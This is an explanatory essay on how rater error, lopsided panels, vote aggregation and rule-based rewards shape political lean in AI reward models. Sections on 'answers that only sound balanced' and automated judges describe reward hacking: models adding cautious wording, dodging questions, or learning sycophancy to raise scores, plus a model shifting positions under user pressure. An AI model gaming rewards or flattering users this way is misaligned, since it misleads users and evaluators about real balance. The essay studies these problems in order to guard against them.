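Suppose raters press the wrong button in a fraction e of comparisons, regardless of the answers' content. If a share p of raters really prefer answer A, the share who appear to prefer it is e + p × (1 − 2e). The errors multiply the gap between A's share and an even split by 1 − 2e. When e is 0.2, a 60–40 preference looks like 56–44.

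Raters still prefer the better answer more often, but by a smaller margin that is harder to detect. For closely matched answers, the number of ratings needed rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − 2e)², where e is the probability that a rating is reversed at random. This factor is about 2.8 when e is 0.2.

If half the answers have a fault and two raters make independent mistakes at this same error rate, e, their Krippendorff's alpha will be (1 − 2e)². An error rate of 0.2 gives an alpha of 0.36, slightly below the 0.39 of BABE's trained raters. If all the disagreement among those raters had been random, a developer could have made up for it by collecting two to three times as many labels.

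More ratings do not reduce a lean that raters share. Suppose people on two sides of an issue judge answers L and M.

| Who approves | Answer L | Answer M |
|---|---|---|
| Side one | 90% | 70% |
| Side two | 30% | 65% |
| Panel with 70% from side one and 30% from side two | 72% | 68.5% |
| Panel with equal numbers from each side | 60% | 67.5% |

The lopsided panel prefers L and the even panel prefers M, although nobody on either panel made a mistake or changed their mind. M also has the maximum equal approval of the two answers. L overtakes M once side one makes up more than about 64 per cent of the panel. A developer could easily assemble such a panel by accident. Of the crowd workers who labelled sentences for MBIC and were on the left or right, about 62 per cent were on the left.

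Collecting more ratings from the lopsided panel makes the answer it favours, L, more likely to come out ahead. L does so about 71 per cent of the time with 100 ratings of each answer, and nearly always with 10,000.

The developer could not detect this problem by measuring how often raters agree. Two raters from side one agree about L 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while two chosen at random from the even panel agree only 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A developer who chose the panel with the higher agreement would pick people from side one, and the Spearman-Brown formula would give a higher reliability estimate for their average rating. A model trained on their ratings would learn to write answers like L.

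### How pooled comparisons count votes

The panel example averages people's approval of each answer, but training on comparisons combines their views differently. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when the data do not show who made each choice, the Bradley-Terry method ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others.

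The Borda count doesn't reflect how much an answer matters to each person. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains an assistant for college applicants on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. Those from high-income families slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users a little but badly hurts those who need it.

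An answer's rank can also depend on which other answers the developer collected. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer a one-sided answer about the congestion charge to a balanced one, so the one-sided answer ranks first. The developer then adds a clumsy version of the balanced answer. Everyone thinks it is worse than the original, but the other 40 per cent still prefer it to the one-sided answer. The one-sided answer still wins 60 per cent of its comparisons, but the balanced answer now wins an average of 70 per cent (40 per cent against the one-sided answer and 100 per cent against the clumsy one), so it ranks first.

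Raters who understand this may have a reason to lie. If the 60 per cent falsely said that the balanced answer was worse than the clumsy one, the balanced answer's average would fall to 40 per cent and the one-sided answer would win again. Siththaranjan and colleagues use voting theory to show that raters can gain from misreporting their preferences. Raters are probably more tempted to do this with political answers than with recipes, especially if they know that their choices will train a widely used model.

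### Political lean in reward models

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) provides early evidence of a political lean in reward models. The researchers gave three open reward models 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. All three models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. The gap was wider in larger models, though these were also trained differently. It was especially wide on climate change, but on taxation the right-leaning statements scored higher.

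Fulay and colleagues then trained new reward models only to tell true statements from false ones. After they removed the small amount of political material they found in the training data, left-leaning statements still scored higher in 11 of 12 cases. Raters' political preferences therefore can't be the only source of the lean. But GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements and may have phrased one side's views in ways that the reward models scored higher.

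Later results don't fit a simple left-right account. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models with Americans' answers to 493 opinion-survey questions. The models best matched people from the South and people with less formal education, and were a poor match for people with more extreme political views. The ranking of demographic groups was similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. Elle also tried to steer the scores towards particular groups by changing the prompt, but found no evidence that this overcame the biases.

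Both studies tested UltraRM and an OpenAssistant model, so different models can't fully explain the contrast. But the studies measured different things. Fulay and colleagues checked which of two partisan statements scored higher, while Elle compared the scores for all of a question's possible answers with the spread of answers within each group. A reward model that gave every answer a similar score would look most like a group whose members disagreed among themselves, even if it scored left-leaning statements slightly higher.

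*EVALUESTEER* (2025) placed reward models on a map of cultural values based on the World Values Survey. The models favoured answers expressing secular values and self-expression. When one answer matched a user's values and another matched the user's preferred writing style, the models tended to favour the one that matched the style.

Some of a reward model's values come from the language model it is built on. Christian and colleagues compared ten reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma-based ones to words about love and relationships. The researchers then trained their own reward models from both starting points on the same data. The gap narrowed as they added data, but removing most of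 it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. When they started from Qwen, a Chinese model, a gap remained even after 100,000.

These tests covered single words about general values, so they don't show how much data it would take to remove a political lean. But expert panels produce far fewer than 100,000 ratings. Forum AI, for example, tested its neutrality judge on about 160 answers. A small set of ratings, even from a perfectly balanced panel, could leave much of the starting model's lean in place.

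### What training does with disagreement

Developers often use a majority vote to reduce several people's choices to one adjudicated label before training, which hides any disagreement. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) recovered the individual choices behind two datasets of general requests to AI models. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39 per cent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent of those in HelpSteer2. The usual public version of HelpSteer2 left out the examples with the most disagreement.

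Most of the disagreement had causes other than carelessness. Zhang and colleagues examined samples of the disputed pairs and found that length contributed to 38 per cent of the disputes from MultiPref and 44 per cent of those from HelpSteer2, while mistakes in the answers contributed to 14 and 24 per cent respectively. Other disputes were about vague requests, formatting or whether the model should have refused.

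Standard reward models gave disputed pairs of answers score differences much like those for pairs that raters agreed on. Training on every individual choice instead of the majority vote made the models less decisive overall but no better at identifying disputed pairs. Individual choices should in theory help, because a 60–40 split implies a small difference in scores, but a reward model has to predict scores for new answers from patterns such as length and may not learn which patterns divide people.

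AI judges also picked a winner about as often when people disagreed about a pair as when they agreed. In MultiPref, the rates were 73.8 per cent and 73.1 per cent respectively. If such a judge supplied the ratings, the training data would not show that people had disagreed.

Hiring experts may not remove the disagreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health. They had detailed written scales and a 90-minute training session, but the reliability of their ratings was poor on all eight criteria. Only about 27 per cent of the variation reflected differences between the answers.

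The psychiatrists agreed least on whether an answer made the AI's limits clear, where alpha was −0.203. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 out of 5, and explained in an interview that a high mark required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. When the second gave a 4, the first nearly always gave a 2, and the average of 3 represents neither psychiatrist's view.

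Jafari and colleagues conclude that such disagreement comes from different professional philosophies and that better measurement would not resolve it. A rule stating whether a reminder was necessary could have made these two psychiatrists agree, but only by adopting one psychiatrist's standard.

Comparing answers in pairs would remove some of the disagreement too, because a strict rater and a lenient one can still prefer the same answer. But a psychiatrist who gives nearly every answer a 2 has no preference between most pairs, so the others' standards would determine what the reward model learned. The three psychiatrists also disagreed more about answers on suicide, self-harm and hallucinations than on attention disorders, so a developer who dropped the disputed examples would lose many of the cases where guidance mattered most.

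### Answers that only sound balanced

Training favours answers with high scores, and the highest-scoring answer is often one that the reward model overrates. Suppose each answer's score is the sum of its real quality and an unrelated error, each varying by about one point. If a developer generates ten answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, its score will overstate its quality by about 1.1 points on average. With 1,000 answers, the average overstatement will be about 2.3 points. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

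Raters judging impartiality could mistakenly favor cautious wording. If they reward phrases such as "this is a complex issue" and few of them notice missing arguments, a model can raise its score just by adding such a phrase to a one-sided answer, without telling readers anything more about the dispute.

Reward models overrate some kinds of empty writing. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as vagueness or jargon. Four reward models disagreed with the majority of human raters on more than half of the pairs testing vagueness and more than half of those testing jargon. The vagueness questions were about language technology, not politics, but raters have even less to object to in a vague political answer.

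A small imbalance in the training data may be enough to cause this. When only one of two answers contained jargon, people had preferred the one with jargon 54.4 per cent of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models learn to apply such weak patterns as general rules. They retrained a model on extra pairs in which the vaguer, wordier or more flattering answer was marked as worse. Across all the features they tested, the rate at which the model's preferences conflicted with those of most people fell only from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent.

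A model may also learn to avoid the question. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues describe how developers could reward a related but indirect reply to a political question. They warn that such replies can frustrate users and still be slanted. For example, a model asked how much a government should spend on schools might state the current figure instead, which may sound like an endorsement.

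An automated judge is even easier to exploit than a human panel, because a developer can run it millions of times. If it catches 85 per cent of failing answers, training will tend to push the model towards the kinds of failure it misses. The judge's error rate before training is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy afterwards.

Ratings of single answers also don't measure what happens later in a conversation. Vetto, a company that sells AI evaluations, had a simulated user press five models for political agreement over 26 to 30 messages. Four AI judges found that Gemini 3.1 Pro kept a stable position in 4 per cent of conversations, compared with 61 per cent for Grok 4.3. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro had given both sides in 93 per cent of its short answers to *The Washington Post*. The judges were unanimous on only 55 to 66 per cent of verdicts, depending on the model, and Vetto warns that they may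 have political leanings of their own. Still, the gap between Gemini's two results is large enough to suggest that training on single answers would not stop a model from shifting its position under pressure.

### Keeping the spread, or choosing a jury

A reward model can predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, a method Siththaranjan and colleagues call distributional preference learning. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged whether answers were helpful and others whether they were harmless. Wide ranges showed where the two aims conflicted. Marking down answers with a wide range made the reward model much less likely to favour answers to disguised harmful requests.

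Zhang and colleagues trained similar models to spot disputed pairs. Their best model could tell a disputed pair from one that raters agreed on about 65 per cent of the time, while standard models did slightly worse than chance. A version that predicted an average and a spread predicted which answer people preferred as well as standard models did. A reward model can therefore keep the spread without losing accuracy, but the developer has to pay several people to rate each training example, and the model will still miss many disputes.

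Marking down answers with a wide spread of ratings would not have helped answer M in the panel example. With yes-or-no ratings, the spread depends only on the average and is widest when approval is near 50 per cent. On the lopsided panel, M's 68.5 per cent approval has a slightly wider spread than L's 72 per cent, so the penalty would increase L's lead. The developer has to know which side each rater is on to see that the two sides' approval differs by 60 points for L and only 5 for M.

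Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, used this information to build a system that predicts how each rater would judge a new item. The developer decides how many jury seats go to people with particular characteristics. The system repeatedly fills those seats with matching raters from the dataset, predicts their votes and reports the typical result. A developer with the lopsided panel could give each side half the seats and get a preference for M without collecting new ratings.

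Rebalancing makes the result less precise, but only slightly if the panel is somewhat lopsided. When 100 ratings split 70–30 and each side gets equal weight, the result is about as precise as one from 84 evenly split ratings. If they split 95–5, it is only as precise as one from 19, because five people's ratings get half the weight.

The developer also has to ask raters about their politics and decide who sits on the jury. Gordon and colleagues' method makes that decision explicit, whereas a developer who pools everyone's ratings makes it through recruitment, perhaps without noticing. But the method can't show that an even political split is right. When one side has much better evidence, an evenly split jury might favour false balance.

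### Rewarding approval from both sides

A developer could also base an answer's reward only on its approval from the less satisfied side. In the panel example, L would then score 30 and M would score 65, however many panelists came from each side.

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes a related method for Community Notes, the social network X's system for adding users' notes to misleading posts. The system publishes a note when people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. In the proposed method, a reward model would predict how different types of user would rate a note, and training would reward the part of the predicted approval that doesn't depend on a user's viewpoint. The paper calls this "Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback" and presents it as an untested direction for research.

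The PARETO survey evaluated answers without training a model on the ratings, but it gives some idea of what might be lost by training for two-sided approval. Each side's approval was about 8 per cent lower for balanced answers than for answers that took its own side. Stray and colleagues treat this loss as a measure of how tempted people would be to switch to an AI model that agrees with them. It seems low enough for a balanced product to keep most of its users. Across all seven survey questions, 42 per cent of ratings of balanced answers were highly favourable, compared with 34 per cent for one-sided answers, because a one-sided answer pleases only one side.

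The loss could be more serious if a developer trained on ordinary users' feedback. When users ask about the congestion charge, supporters and opponents may each reward answers that favour their own side. A model that can infer which side a user is on could learn to give each side a different one-sided answer. Two-sided approval prevents this because raters from both camps have to judge the same answer.

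A model trained to win approval from both sides could still learn to exploit the measure, through cautious wording that both sides like or false claims that one side likes and the other doesn't notice. PARETO's participants rated answers from models that hadn't been trained to win their approval, so its results don't show how well the measure would work once a model had learned to exploit it.

### Training on written rules

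Developers can also write a list of what they want and have an AI model score answers against it. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) turned the published constitution for Anthropic's Claude, which describes how the model should behave, into 329 separately scored items and used 89 of them in its experiments. An answer's reward is the weighted sum of its scores, so a developer can see what is being rewarded and change it.

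The list has separate items for liberal and conservative argumentation, so an answer that develops both cases gets different scores from one that develops neither. This should make it harder for vague wording to pass as balance. When the researchers raised the weight on conservative arguments and lowered the weight on liberal ones by the same amount, the trained models moved to the right, even on topics left out of training. The researchers could move two of the three models across the whole range of political lean found in a set of existing models, or beyond it.

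The constitution did not fully determine the reward. To set the starting weights, each model ranked sample answers using the constitution as a guide. The rankings from one model, Gemma, implied a positive weight for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), although the constitution discourages it. Gaebler and colleagues could correct this weight because they could see it. Penalising sycophancy made all three models' ratings of a text depend much less on whether the user claimed to like it.

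A list of rules can also block some biases in human ratings. Gaebler and colleagues altered preference data so that it increasingly favoured job recommendations matching gender stereotypes. Standard reward models passed the bias on to the trained models, but rule-based ones hardly did. The list had an item for treating men and women differently but no way to express which treatment was preferred, so the rule-based reward models could learn little of the bias.

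Political lean probably would not be blocked in the same way. The list has an item for each side's arguments, so a one-sided panel could produce a higher weight for one item than the other. The developer could at least see the imbalance and set the two weights equal.

But equal weights may not produce impartial answers. Giving each side the same number of arguments may be fair on one question and false balance on another. Gaebler and colleagues measured political lean by having GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, judge whether liberals or conservatives would like an answer more, so their neutral point depends on that model's judgement. They acknowledge that their method can't determine which priorities a developer should choose. They also trained on the best answers from a fixed set, which gives a model less opportunity to exploit the scoring than continuous training against the reward would.

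### What developers disclose

Anthropic has published some of the written traits it uses to train Claude to be politically even-handed. One is to discuss political topics "as objectively and fairly as possible", and another is to respect traditional values and institutions alongside progressive viewpoints. In what Anthropic calls character training, Claude earns a higher reward the closer its answers come to such traits. The company has trained models on traits of this kind since early 2024.

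The published traits show Anthropic's aims, but its account does not explain how it scores an answer against a trait, how much weight each trait gets or whether people on both sides checked the results. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. A model could satisfy this trait with a slanted answer if readers don't notice the slant, and over-optimisation exploits the same weakness. Anthropic also tells Claude to be accurate and comprehensive, which should limit the problem if answers that leave out arguments earn less reward for comprehensiveness.

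Anthropic says it both trains and evaluates Claude for even-handedness. Claude's high scores on the company's test are therefore evidence that the training achieved what the company wanted, but weaker evidence that people outside the company would find the answers impartial.

Stray and colleagues write that AI companies have tuned their models against various neutrality evaluations, and criticise the companies' own tests as proprietary and opaque. The criticism is too broad, since Anthropic released its test prompts and its instructions to the judge. But outsiders can't check the ratings behind a reward model in the same way. Jafari and colleagues cite a review of major papers on training with human feedback, which found that most of the papers did not report how well their raters agreed. Without the individual ratings and some information about the raters, readers can't tell whether the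 panel a model learned from was balanced.

### Testing with a separate panel

The most direct check on all these methods is to have people who were not involved in the training rate the finished model's answers. If the reward keeps rising during training but these raters' approval stops improving, the model has probably begun to exploit the reward, and the developer can go back to an earlier version.

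The panel that tests the trained model has to differ from the training raters in ways that affect their ratings, because a second lopsided panel would approve of answer L for the same reason as the first. A company that supplied the training ratings should not run the test with the same experts and codebook. Gaebler and colleagues kept some topics out of training and used a different AI model to judge the results. This guards against some kinds of exploitation, but not against errors that AI models share.

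Some raters should also have the time and sources to look for missing facts. A panel that spends two minutes on each answer could be as impressed by cautious wording as the training raters were. If adding cautious wording to an answer raises the panel's approval but adding the opponents' best argument does not, neither the panel's ratings nor a reward model trained on similar ones reliably measures balance.

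Such a test is expensive. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in one side's approval from 70 to 65 per cent, a developer would need about 1,400 independent ratings from that side for each version of the model. The developer would also need new raters, or at least new questions, from time to time. Once the panel's ratings are used to choose between versions, the panel becomes part of the training, and the model can also begin to adapt to the biases the panel misses.
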